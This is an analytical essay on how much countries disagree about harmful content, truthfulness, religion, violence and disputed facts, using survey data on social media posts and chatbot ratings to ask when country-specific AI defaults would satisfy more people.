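Ratings of harmful content only partly support the idea that countries agree about violence but disagree about sex, religion and politics. In ten democracies, most people wanted social media platforms to remove incitement to violence. But in another survey, countries' severity rankings differed about as much for violent content as for sexual content. People disagree more about comments on religion and sexuality than about most comments, though much of that disagreement may be within countries.

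Most of this evidence concerns social media posts, and people may judge a chatbot's response differently. A chatbot that refuses a request withholds help, but it doesn't silence anyone in the way that removing a post does. Someone who reads an obscene story from a chatbot has also usually requested it, while a post reaches people who never asked to see it. Offence may therefore matter less with a chatbot, although the 33-country survey on free speech found that people are less willing to accept offensive content from AI than from other people. Practical harm may matter more, because a chatbot can explain how to make a weapon to someone who couldn't have worked it out alone. Ratings of posts are therefore a better guide to which subjects divide countries than to what a chatbot should refuse.

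### Which harms countries rank differently

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant judged a random half of 66 kinds of harmful content, so about 100 people in each country judged each kind. For each kind, they imagined a post, such as one calling people from a certain country insects, and said how much they would fine its author and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers combined the two amounts into a severity score and ranked the harms in each country from 1 (most severe) to 66.

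Countries ranked the harms fairly similarly. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Every country put at least one harm to vulnerable groups, such as child abuse, among its six worst, and clickbait came last or second to last everywhere. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the disagreements and argue against a single set of rules for the whole world. Even the two countries furthest apart broadly agreed about the order, though a correlation of 0.63 allows large differences over particular harms.

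The researchers sorted the harms into nine topics. The table shows which countries gave each topic its most and least severe median rank.

| Topic | Most severe median rank | Least severe median rank | Gap in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 15 (Egypt) | 42 (Turkey) | 27 |
| Regulated goods, such as marijuana | 23 (Vietnam) | 48.5 (Egypt) | 25.5 |
| Violence, such as images of mutilated people | 23 (United States) | 46 (Philippines) | 23 |
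| Sexual content | 21.5 (Egypt) | 43.5 (Vietnam) | 22 |
| Self-harm | 23.5 (Indonesia) | 40.5 (Vietnam) | 17 |
| Other harm to people, such as theft | 32 (Vietnam) | 46.5 (United States) | 14.5 |
| Harm to vulnerable groups | 5.5 (United States) | 18.5 (Egypt) | 13 |
| Financial harm | 15 (Vietnam) | 22 (Egypt) | 7 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 56.5 (Indonesia and Vietnam) | 61.5 (Egypt and Turkey) | 5 |

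The gap for violence was as wide as the gap for sexual content. Americans and Brazilians ranked violence far higher than people in the other six countries. But the violence topic includes graphic images and sadism, so the countries may have differed over what people should have to see rather than over whether to help someone commit violence. The gap for mass-scale harm was even wider, mainly because of Turkey; its median rank in the other seven countries was between 15 and 27.

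The rankings of some individual harms differed much more between countries. The largest gap between any two countries was 45 places for sexualised content about minors and for depictions of self-injury, 43 for adult sexual activity, sexually explicit language and the sale of marijuana, and 39 for voter fraud. None of the nine topics covers religion or politics as such, so the study is a poor test of those subjects. The list of harms comes from the published rules of social media companies, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an American perspective shaped it.

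Chance accounts for some of this movement. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 150,000 on the study's scale from 0 to 550,000, a harm in the middle of the American ranking would typically land six or seven places from its true position. The gap between a harm's highest and lowest rank across eight countries would then average nearly 20 places, even if people everywhere held the same views. Gaps of more than 40 places are too wide for chance alone to explain, and the topic medians are less affected by chance because each combines several harms. Countries agree strongly about the worst harms partly because a harm that ranks near the top overall has little room to move up.

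The study compares how countries rank harms, not how strict they are overall. Because currencies and people's ideas of a large fine differ, the researchers rescaled everyone's answers to the same minimum and maximum. If Egyptians fined everything twice as heavily as Americans, the two countries would look identical. A company also needs to know how strict countries are, because it has to decide what to allow as well as which content is worst.

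### Incitement and hateful posts

Researchers at Oxford and the Technical University of Munich directly measured how strict people are about online content in Content Warning, a survey of about 13,500 people in ten countries in October and November 2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 79% of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. Support was highest in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia, at 86%, compared with 63% in the United States. Only 17% of respondents thought users should be able to post offensive content criticising certain groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

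The survey also included an experiment in which participants imagined a post that called for members of a group to be punished and described them as "filthy animals". The wording stayed the same, but some participants were told that the post attacked people for their ethnicity, and others that it attacked people for their gender or sexual orientation. Participants then chose whether the platform should leave the post up, label it, show it to fewer people, delete it or suspend its author. Overall, 72% chose deletion or suspension, and 7% chose to leave the post up.

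The between-country shares in the table are estimates from the published percentages. The first two are ranges because figures are available for only some countries. The low end is the share if the remaining countries gave identical answers, and the high end is the share if they differed as much as the published figures allow, with no country below the United States on incitement.

| Opinion | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Estimated between-country share |
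|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should remove incitement to violence | 63% (United States) | 86% (Germany, Brazil and Slovakia) | 2–7% |
| Users should be able to post offensive content about groups | 9% (Brazil) | 29% (United States) | 2–6% |
| Delete the post or suspend its author: attack on ethnicity | 60% (United States) | 83% (France) | 2.2% |
| Delete the post or suspend its author: attack on sexual orientation | 60% (United States) | 84% (France) | 2.5% |
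| Delete the post or suspend its author: attack on gender | 48% (United States) | 84% (South Africa) | 4.7% |

The estimated share of disagreement that lies between countries is almost the same for incitement to violence as for offensive speech, so incitement did not clearly divide these countries less. Total disagreement is also almost the same, since roughly four-fifths of people took the majority view on each.

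Countries differed only very slightly more over attacks on sexual orientation than over attacks on ethnicity, although sexuality had the highest between-country share of any subject in the World Values Survey. Someone can disapprove of homosexuality and still want a platform to delete a post that calls gay people animals. Countries might have differed more over a milder post, such as one calling homosexuality a sin.

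The United States accounts for much of the difference between countries. With the three versions of the post combined, the between-country share for deletion or suspension is 2.9%, or 1.8% without the Americans. The order of countries also depended on the question. bidt's *Public Attitudes on Content Moderation and Freedom of Expression*, a summary from a German research institute, lists Germany among the countries that emphasise free expression, but Germans were among the most in favour of removing incitement to violence. Slovaks were equally in favour of removing it, but slightly less likely than average to delete the hateful post or suspend its author.

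Political differences within a country can be almost as large as the largest differences between countries. In Britain, support for deletion or suspension was 24 points lower among people well to the right than among people well to the left, compared with a gap of 26 points between France and the United States. In Slovakia, people on the left and right hardly differed.

All ten countries are democracies, and none is in Asia or the Middle East. The share of disagreement that lies between countries might be larger in a survey that included Egypt and Indonesia, particularly for posts about religion or sexuality.

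### Comments about religion, sexuality and politics

A study of more countries found that differences between them account for a similarly small share of the disagreement about offensive language. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated about 40 of the 4,554 comments. Differences between countries accounted for 2.9% of the variation in ratings, differences between eight wider regions for another 0.7%, and differences between individuals for 39.5%.

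The rest of the variation presumably comes from the comments themselves and from inconsistency in individual ratings. If we exclude it, country and region together account for about 8% of the lasting differences in how readily people call something offensive. This figure covers only overall strictness, so it doesn't reflect cases where one country is stricter about religion and another about sex.

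People in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina gave the highest average ratings, and people in China gave by far the lowest. The researchers warn that the Chinese result may reflect an unusual sample, in which more than two-thirds of participants were aged 30 to 50. All participants had to be proficient in English, which probably made them more alike than the populations of their countries.

The same ratings offer the best available comparison by subject. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) published them as a dataset and compared how much the eight regions disagreed about different kinds of comment. It treated the majority opinion in each region as a yes or no and measured the spread of these verdicts. The average spread was 0.47 for comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation, 0.41 for a random selection of contentious comments, and 0.31 for comments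 chosen for their moral language. The comments that most divided the regions included one complaining about transgender athletes, one asking whether public support for same-sex marriage changes God's law, and one daring Donald Trump's supporters to defend a Christian it called a child predator.

The measure can't show that religion, gender and sexual orientation divide countries, though people expect them to. Some regional verdicts rested on as few as three people. If opinion about a comment were evenly split in every region, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 for these subjects. So people in every region may disagree about such comments, with hardly any difference between regions.

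Another result in *D3CODE* makes this more plausible. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. Two people from the same region are therefore little more likely to find the same comments offensive than two people from different regions.

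Nationality also made a modest difference in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, which covered 1,580 posts and 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. On average, the majority verdicts of two countries matched on 79% of the posts, compared with 81% for two groups of five people picked at random from all the countries. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain, at 84%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74%.

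Even this small national effect may be an overestimate. The researchers told people to judge from their own cultural perspective and to think about how others of their nationality would see the post. That encourages people to report a national norm, which would make people from the same country look more alike. The researchers also recruited Americans, Singaporeans and the other participants through three different companies, so some of the difference between countries may come from the companies' panels. The posts covered race, religion, gender and sexuality, but the researchers did not compare countries on each subject separately.

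### Ratings of chatbot responses

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on how an AI system should behave, because its participants rated a chatbot's responses. In the study, 173 people in India and the United States judged 990 conversations in which other people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation received 60 to 70 sets of ratings, and the 24 questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political references.

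*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared the United States and India using ratings from 96 people. For a typical conversation, two Americans differed on about one of the 24 questions, while two Indians differed on more than two. It found significant differences between the countries, but these figures measure disagreement within each country and don't show whether Indians were stricter than Americans.

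The researchers recruited participants from two pools, and Indians in one pool disagreed with one another almost twice as much as Indians in the other. The more divided pool included only 12 Indians, so a few unusual people could have produced this result. Nineteen participants took part in two rounds four months apart, and 11 of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. This inconsistency lowers the between-country share, as it does in surveys.

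Neither paper compares India and the United States by topic, but researchers could do so with the published ratings. Experts have labelled the topic and degree of harm for 400 of the 990 conversations. Comparing conversations about politics, race and medicine would directly test whether disagreement between countries about AI responses depends on the topic. The comparison would cover only two countries and a chatbot that is now several generations out of date.

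A newer project, *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), asks people from several Asian countries to rate responses to prompts that combine text and images, scoring safety and cultural appropriateness separately. The distinction is useful because a joke about a religious leader might be culturally inappropriate in Pakistan without being unsafe, and a company could reasonably treat the two problems differently. But the project is too small to measure how much of the disagreement lies between countries. Its Indian group had 12 people, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Raters also judged safety within an assigned cultural context, so their ratings may reflect what they think is normal in a country rather than what they want from an AI system.

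### Local knowledge and local standards

Countries can give different ratings because some people don't understand what they are reading. In the five-country study of hate speech, researchers looked for likely reasons why countries disagreed about 400 posts. Ambiguity was the most common, at 44%, ahead of subjective judgement, at 38%. Sarcasm caused more disagreement than any other single feature. Countries also agreed less about posts collected from local forums and news channels in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa than about posts from an existing, mostly American collection. An American who doesn't know that "pikey" is a British slur against Travellers might call a post containing it harmless without being more tolerant of slurs.

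For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) collected harmful prompts from native speakers of eight languages, who labelled each one as a global harm, recognisable anywhere, or a local harm, recognisable only with knowledge of a particular culture or history. About a third of the prompts were local. One was a question in Filipino about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education.

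That prompt is local because few people elsewhere have heard of the Badjao. Anyone who learned who they are would probably object to it for the same reason a Filipino would. The proportion of local harms therefore does not measure disagreement between countries, and it also depends on which prompts the speakers happened to write. For prompts like this one, a chatbot needs to know more about the country but can apply the same standard everywhere. It needs a different standard only if people who understand the content still disagree about it along national lines.

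### Clear and disputed requests for violence

None of these studies asked people in several countries whether a chatbot should refuse to help someone commit a murder. The closest evidence is the support for removing incitement to violence. Agreement about the chatbot is probably stronger, because some of the Americans who would leave a threatening post online may be defending free speech, or may want others to be able to reply to it. Neither reason applies to a private request for advice on poisoning a neighbour.

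Agreement is much less certain when people disagree about whether the violence is legitimate. A parent might ask how to smack a child without causing injury, which is legal in some countries and a crime in others. A homeowner might ask how much force to use against a burglar. Someone living under occupation might ask how to sabotage a military vehicle, and people's views of that request could depend on which army is the occupier. These users may all agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with violence, but some wouldn't think that rule covers their own request.

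Such cases seem to divide countries more. In the 54-country study, 16% of the variation in attitudes justifying violence against women by their partners lay between countries, several times the estimated share for hateful posts. Jiang and colleagues found a 36-place gap between countries in how severely people ranked firearm sales. In the hate speech study, one post on which countries disagreed accused an Irish person of supporting terrorists because they backed the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland. The researchers attributed that disagreement to people's own views on a divisive topic.

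One post and one ranking can't establish a pattern in views on armed resistance and self-defence, but they are enough to make a single category for violence a bad idea. If researchers grouped requests about murder with requests about smacking children, near-unanimous answers about murder could hide disagreement between countries about smacking. A company that relied on the combined figure might then apply one worldwide rule to both.

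## Agreement on principles, disagreement on cases

Within a single topic, the share of disagreement that lies between countries depends on the question. On accuracy, for example, countries will hardly differ over whether a chatbot should tell the truth, but the countries that claim a disputed island may disagree almost completely about who owns it. The share also depends on which countries take part, how translators word the questions, and how people in each country use rating scales.

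### What people mean by accuracy

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examines what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave. About 49% asked for truthfulness, more than twice as many as made any other request, and nobody asked for the opposite. Most used only words such as "factual" or "correct", but those who went into detail wanted different things. Some wanted the chatbot to gather information from all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted expert consensus or reputable sources, and a smaller group trusted processes such as peer review. Some wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness suppresses.

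No chatbot can satisfy both people who want it to follow expert consensus and people who want it to give every side equal weight. If a user asks whether Covid vaccines are safe, following consensus means summarising the medical evidence, while giving equal weight means devoting half the answer to sceptics. One PRISM participant who asked about this dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, though that person may well have wanted truthfulness too.

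*PRISM-X* (2026) sorts people's wishes into finer groups, with separate ones for factual truth, not lying, admitting uncertainty and presenting several viewpoints. The share of disagreement that lies between countries could differ from group to group.

The form of the question also affects how much disagreement appears. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that PRISM participants also rated how important it was for an AI to be factual and informative, giving an average of 88.7 out of 100. So largely the same people look nearly unanimous on a rating scale but evenly split if a researcher counts who mentioned truthfulness unprompted. Many of those who didn't mention it probably took it for granted.

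The written answers varied somewhat by region. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than comparable participants to ask for truthfulness. If two groups of equal size differed by that much, the difference between them would account for less than 2% of the total disagreement. The regions might differ more over which kind of truthfulness they want, but the study didn't compare them on that.

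Letting people choose between responses doesn't solve the problem, because they can't always tell which one is accurate. Chen and colleagues found that, of the features they measured, length was the most strongly associated with PRISM participants' ratings, and that people perceived longer responses as more factual. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found a stronger preference in PRISM for wordier responses (0.26 on its measure) than for factually correct ones (0.13). In the 1,500-answer study, researchers checked 50 of the conversations and found two in which the user had picked the response with the most mistakes.

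### Facts that divide countries

The Holocaust is among the most thoroughly documented events in history, but acceptance of the record varies widely. ADL (2025), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, surveyed more than 58,000 adults in 103 countries and territories. Overall, 48% recognised the Holocaust's historical accuracy, but only 16% did in the Middle East and North Africa and 23% in sub-Saharan Africa. An opinion article in eJewishPhilanthropy put the figure for the European Union at nearly 80%. If the European Union and the Middle East and North Africa were two countries of equal size, about 41% of the disagreement would lie between them. That is more than the World Values Survey average for religion or sexuality, though those averages cover many countries and this compares two very different regions.

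Some of the gap may come from differences in method. ADL used different fieldwork companies in the Middle East and North Africa than elsewhere, and interviewed people by telephone, online or face to face depending on the country.

The 41% also combines ignorance with disbelief. A fifth of respondents worldwide had never heard of the Holocaust, and only 4% called it a myth, as ABC 17 News reports. Someone who has never heard of it has no reason to want a chatbot to deny it. In Qatar, outright denial was at 29%. If Qatar were compared with an equally large country at the worldwide 4%, 11% of the disagreement about denial would lie between the two countries, about a quarter of the figure for accepting the historical record.

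Publics can also disagree about a recent atrocity. Daily Alert's *Poll* (2025) reports a survey by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research in which 86% of Palestinians said Hamas had committed no atrocities against Israeli civilians, despite extensive evidence of the killings on October 7, 2023. The Wilson Center's *A Year on, October 7 Reinforces Dueling Narratives Among Israelis and Palestinians* reports a joint Palestinian-Israeli survey in which 66% of Israeli Jews believed genocidal aspirations drove the attack. These figures can't give a between-country share, because one question is about what happened and the other is about motive. But if 5% of Israelis also said Hamas had committed no atrocities, two-thirds of the disagreement on that question would lie between the two publics, weighted equally.

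Sometimes the dispute is partly about a word. Official accounts and most people in Turkey reject the term genocide for the deportation and massacre of Armenians in 1915, according to the Turkish think tank PODEM. In Germany, 74% approved of parliament's decision to recognise it as genocide, in a poll reported in Armenpress' *74% of Germans approve Bundestag recognition of Armenian Genocide*. A Turk and a German who disagree about the word might still agree that large numbers of Armenians died, so the share of disagreement that lies between countries could be much lower for a question about the deaths than for one about the name.

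Borders are different again, because ownership is a legal and political claim as well as a fact. South Korea controls a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. In a Japanese survey described by The Japan Times (2014), about 73% of respondents knew of the islets and considered them Japanese territory (77.0% of the 95.1% who knew of them). South Korea's government formally protested against a similar poll, according to Business Recorder. If 2% of South Koreans called the islets Japanese, 54% of the disagreement would lie between the two countries.

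Telling a chatbot to rely on good sources may not settle how it should answer a disputed question. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. The model favoured Russia when it answered without documents, but favoured Ukraine when it was given documents, most of which supported Ukraine. People who agree that a chatbot should use reliable sources can still disagree about which sources are reliable.

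### Neutrality and respect for religion

Political neutrality is nearly as popular as accuracy among people who bring it up. Of the 282 people who mentioned in their PRISM answers whether an AI should be biased or try to influence its users, 265 were against it. But some objected to a Western or "white male eurocentric" outlook, and others to a "woke/liberal" one. A change that made the chatbot seem more neutral to one group would make it seem more biased to the other.

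Neutrality usually means presenting several viewpoints, which about 10% of participants asked for. Some wanted this only where there is no consensus, and others wanted it in general. This disagreement is about method, and there is no obvious reason for it to follow national borders.

Particular cases are more likely to divide countries when one of them is involved in the dispute. In 2006, majorities in Britain, Germany and Poland thought American detention policies at Guantánamo Bay were illegal, while a slight majority of Americans thought they were legal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *World Opinion on Terrorism*. A chatbot that simply called the policies illegal might have seemed accurate to many Germans and partisan to many Americans. A dispute over income tax, by contrast, sets parties in the same country against each other. A researcher testing neutrality would therefore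 probably find a higher between-country share of disagreement with foreign-policy questions than with tax questions.

Respect for religion is also easy to support in general, but people disagree about what it requires. A drawing of Muhammad offends many Muslims however respectful it is, while Christians have painted Jesus for centuries. A historian's account of how a scripture came to be written might offend a devout reader and seem neutral to other readers.

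People don't always disagree more about specific cases than about general principles. For example, people who disagree about whether AI should be allowed to offend religion would probably agree that it can explain when Ramadan begins.

Suppose 95% of people in each of two equally large countries say a chatbot should respect religion, so none of the disagreement on that question lies between the countries. If 80% in one country and 20% in the other say it should draw Muhammad, the between-country share is 36%. If 97% and 95% say it should explain Ramadan, the share is 0.3%. The average for religion is 12%, but it would be close to zero if the researcher had left out the question about drawing Muhammad, and 18% if they had asked only about Muhammad and Ramadan.

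### How the choice of countries changes the share

How much of the disagreement lies between countries depends on which countries are compared, as a poll about the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows. WorldPublicOpinion.org asked people in 17 nations who was behind the attacks, and *International Poll* (2008) reports that majorities in only nine of them named al-Qaeda. The answers were fairly close in four European countries, where 56% named al-Qaeda in Britain and Italy, 63% in France and 64% in Germany, according to the newspaper Dawn. Differences between these four countries account for only 0.6% of the disagreement among their respondents.

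The table shows how that figure changes when other countries are added. The added countries are invented, but 46% was the actual average across the 17 nations. Every country has equal weight.

| Countries in the sample | Average naming al-Qaeda | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Italy, France and Germany | 60% | 0.6% |
| The four and one country at 46% | 57% | 1.7% |
| The four and one country at 15% | 51% | 13% |
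| The four and two countries at 15% | 45% | 18% |
| Twenty countries like the four and one at 15% | 58% | 4% |

Adding a fifth country at 15% raises the share of disagreement that lies between countries from 0.6% to 13%, even though opinions in the original four are unchanged. The new country is 36 points below the new average, and because the calculation squares each country's distance from that average, it accounts for more than three-quarters of the variance between the five countries. Among 20 countries similar to the original four, the same country would have much less effect.

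Adding uninvolved countries to a survey can also lower the share, because they dilute a dispute between two others. Suppose 18 more countries joined the survey about the islets, and 30% of people in each called the islets Japanese. The share would fall from 54% to about 6%, even though Japan and South Korea disagreed as much as before. Most territorial disputes involve only a few countries. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) lists 251 disputed territories with an average of 2.31 claimants each. A worldwide survey could therefore report a low share for a question that divides two neighbours almost completely.

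Survey results on religion and sexuality probably depend less on whether particular neighbouring countries are included, because many countries fall on each side. But the choice of countries still matters. The Claims Conference's *Eight-Country Index of Holocaust Knowledge and Awareness* (2025) covers only the United States and seven European countries, so researchers who relied on it alone would miss the regions where ADL found the least acceptance of the historical record.

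### Translation and rating habits

Translation affects some subjects more than others. A question about whether an answer should have two sentences or ten means much the same in any language, but words such as "respect", "offensive" and "neutral" may be stronger in one language than in another. If a translator chooses a milder word for "insult", people may accept the content more readily, which could hide a real difference between countries or create a false one. The name used for the islets can also favour one side.

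People in different countries can understand a word differently even when it is translated faithfully. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes earlier research in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all valued accessibility in AI for education. Nigerians took it to mean the quality of the output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean personalisation. PRISM avoided translation by recruiting only English speakers, but English words can have different associations in different countries too.

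Habits in using rating scales distort the comparison most on subjects where people largely agree. In PRISM, the standard deviation of the ratings was 16.2 points for being factual and 26.3 for reflecting the participant's own values or culture. Suppose people in one country habitually rate everything 10 points lower than people in another, and the spread within each country matches these figures. The habit alone would produce a between-country share of about 9% for being factual and 3.5% for reflecting values. Factual accuracy would then rank as the subject with more disagreement between countries, although the countries don't really disagree about either.

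Something similar may have raised the share for accuracy in the survey of Germans and Americans, because the Americans rated all four aims higher, by the equivalent of roughly 9 points out of 100 on average.

Researchers can reduce this problem by rescaling each person's answers, as Chen and colleagues did. The rescaled answers show which qualities a person cares about most, but not how much they care overall. Researchers also have to leave out anyone who gives every item the same rating, as 33 of the 1,396 participants did. In the 30-country student survey, a similar correction lowered the share more for religious devotion than for the average item, so uncorrected shares may also exaggerate the gap between topics.

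Counting people who don't know an answer with those who give a different one treats ignorance as disagreement. In the poll about September 11, 25% of respondents said they didn't know who was responsible. Leaving them out raises the proportion naming al-Qaeda from 46% to about 61%. It could also change the between-country share of disagreement considerably if they are concentrated in a few countries. This matters much more for disputed facts than for tone or length, on which almost everybody can give a preference.

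### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between topics has to compare principles with principles, rules with rules and cases with cases. If researchers compared "a chatbot should be truthful" with "a chatbot may draw Muhammad", they would probably conclude that religion divides countries more than accuracy does. If they compared "a chatbot should respect religion" with "the islets belong to Japan", they could reach the opposite conclusion.

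The same people should answer questions on every topic. If students answer about religion and paid online workers answer about accuracy, a difference between the samples can look like a difference between the topics. Researchers should also use the same list of countries for every topic, and choose it before they see any results.

Every question also needs the same response format. An accuracy rating can't fairly be compared with a yes/no question about religion, because the two formats record disagreement differently. The YouGov experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* came close to meeting these conditions, because people in all five countries chose from the same sets of four responses. But it used everyday prompts, so it couldn't compare disagreement about disputed facts with disagreement about religion or politics.

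Each subject also needs several questions at each level of detail, because one unusual case can determine the result. Researchers should calculate the between-country share for each question and then average the shares. Averaging each person's answers first tends to inflate the share, especially for subjects with more questions. Researchers should also publish the range, since an average of 12% could come from ten questions near 12% or from one at 75% and nine at 5%.

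Choosing the cases is the hardest part. A researcher who expects religion to divide countries may test religion with questions about blasphemy and accuracy with questions about capital cities, and the results will confirm the expectation. Drawing cases at random from real users' requests on each subject, in every country in the study, would make this less likely. Rare but highly contentious requests might not appear in such a sample, so researchers would have to test them separately and keep them out of the average.

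## Where country-specific AI behaviour would matter, and where it already exists

A national default satisfies more people than a global one only if most people in some country want the opposite of what the global default gives them. Surveys suggest such clashes over how human-like AI should be and over a few disputed facts. They show none over content that offends religion or incites violence, and the figures needed to check for clashes over sexuality are missing. The national differences that companies have announced, or that researchers have found in chatbots, seem to have less to do with public opinion than with laws, governments and the available training documents.

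### When two defaults satisfy more people than one

In the earlier example of two equally large countries, 90% of people in the first and 30% in the second want a chatbot to write jokes about a religion on request. If both countries must share one rule, allowing the jokes satisfies more people than refusing, 60% overall. With national defaults, the chatbot would write the jokes in the first country and refuse in the second, which would satisfy 90% and 70% of people respectively, or 80% overall, 20 percentage points more than the shared rule.

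If support in the second country were 60%, separate rules would gain nothing, because most people in both countries would want the jokes and both national versions would allow them. If support were 55% in one country and 45% in the other, separate rules would raise satisfaction from 50% to 55%, but 45% of people in each country would still get a rule they don't want.

With more countries, the gain comes entirely from those whose majority wants the opposite of the global default. For each of these countries:

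contribution to the gain = country's share of all users × majority's lead over the minority

The total is the sum of the contributions. In the example with 90% and 30% support, the second country has half of the users, and its majority leads by 70% to 30%, or 40 points, so it contributes half of that, 20 points.

| Support in the two countries | Satisfied by one global default | Satisfied by two national defaults | Gain (points) | Between-country share |
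|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 60% | 80% | 20 | 37.5% |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 60% | 10 | 4% |
| 55% and 45% | 50% | 55% | 5 | 1% |
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 12% |
| 100% and 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 33% |

The share of disagreement that lies between countries is a poor guide to how much national versions would help. That share is three times as high when 90% of one country and 60% of another support a behaviour as when 60% and 40% do, yet only the second pair would benefit from national versions, because their majorities disagree. A third of the disagreement can lie between two countries without national versions bringing any gain. Subjects with large gaps in support are still the best places to look, because the gain for two countries of equal size can't exceed half the gap between them.

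A small country can also benefit greatly from its own version even when overall satisfaction barely changes. If the country with 30% support had only 5% of the users, its own version would raise satisfaction there from 30% to 70%, but overall satisfaction only from 87% to 89%. A company that looked only at the overall figure might decide not to make one.

Personalization could help much more where people in the same country disagree. A chatbot that correctly predicted what each user wanted could satisfy everyone. Even if its predictions were wrong for a quarter of users, it would satisfy 75%. National defaults would satisfy 55% if support were 55% in one country and 45% in the other, and 80% if support were 90% and 30%.

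But a personal setting helps only people who are concerned just with the answers they get themselves. Someone who thinks no chatbot should mock a prophet won't be content with a setting that hides the jokes from them but not from their neighbour.

### Six subjects under this test

The table applies the test to figures from the surveys on values, AI and online content. Every country or group has equal weight in the gains, and people who didn't say yes are assumed to have wanted the opposite.

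| Subject and rule | Support | Gain from national defaults | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion: AI may create content that offends believers | Below 50% in all 33 countries | None | Milder content, such as a gentle joke |
| Political speech: people may criticise the government | 54% to 95% | None | The same question about AI |
| Sexuality | No comparable figures for chatbots | Unknown | Almost everything |
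| Tone: the ideal AI has feelings and emotions | 82% of Chinese and 24% of European Americans | 26 points | More countries, and today's chatbots |
| Accuracy: the islets belong to Japan | 73% in Japan and an assumed 2% in South Korea | 23 points | A South Korean survey |
| Violence: platforms should remove incitement | 63% to 86% | None | Requests to a chatbot, and disputed kinds of violence |

In general surveys of values, religion is one of the topics with the largest share of disagreement between countries. But on the one AI rule for which there are figures, majorities in all 33 countries agree, so a single restrictive default on offensive content would suit more people in each country than a permissive one. A company can infer little from this about milder requests, which are probably more common and on which majorities in different countries could well disagree.

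On political speech, the test favours a permissive default everywhere, provided people want roughly the same freedom for a chatbot as for one another. Even in Pakistan, which had the lowest support in Pew's survey, most people thought others should be able to criticise the government. A Pakistani version that refused requests for such criticism would probably displease more people than it pleased. The calculation doesn't cover insults to a particular leader, or requests that a chatbot argue for one party.

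Majorities in different countries seem most likely to want opposite AI behaviour on sexuality, particularly on content that approves of gay relationships, because countries differ so much over sexual morality. Nobody seems to know how many people who disapprove of homosexuality would still want a chatbot to answer factual questions about it.

Tone produces the largest gain in the table, at 26 points, but replacing European Americans with African Americans, 44% of whom wanted an AI with feelings, cuts it to 6. Tone is also easy to personalize, since a user who finds a chatbot too chatty can tell it so without affecting other users. The best policy may therefore be a national default that people can easily change. For length, much of the disagreement is probably within countries, so the default hardly needs to be national.

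The test is weak on factual questions because it favours the answer each majority wants, whether or not that answer is accurate. Under it, a chatbot would tell Japanese users that the islets are Japanese and Korean users that they are Korean. It could instead tell people in both countries that South Korea controls the islets and Japan claims them, which is true wherever the user lives.

On violence, countries come closest to agreement in clear cases. In the ten-country experiment with a hateful post, 48% of Americans wanted to delete a post attacking people for their gender or suspend its author. If majorities in the other nine countries all favoured doing so, a separate American rule would raise overall satisfaction by only 0.4 points. Disputed cases such as smacking and armed resistance could divide majorities much more sharply, but there are no survey figures to put into the formula.

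### What OpenAI lets a national version change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's approach to localization (changing a model's default behaviour for one country). According to OpenAI, only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, and governments ask for systems that do more than speak their language. It describes local relevance as using local languages and accents, respecting local laws, and reflecting cultural norms and values. The company was already piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods.

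The Estonian pilot would be justified even if majorities in different countries agreed about how AI should behave, because a student preparing for an Estonian exam needs the Estonian syllabus, whatever their values. Much useful localization is of this kind, since tax rules and school systems differ between countries even when opinions don't.

The limits on changing other behaviour come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Instructions from developers come next, then those from users, along with defaults that either group can explicitly override. Guidelines are the weakest because context alone can override them, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the usual avoidance of swearing.

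When OpenAI localizes ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it may change only the guidelines, except where a law requires more. Under its policy, a national version may differ in language or tone, but not in the substance or balance of the facts it presents. OpenAI therefore rules out telling Japanese and Korean users different things about the islets, even though doing so would bring the 23-point gain.

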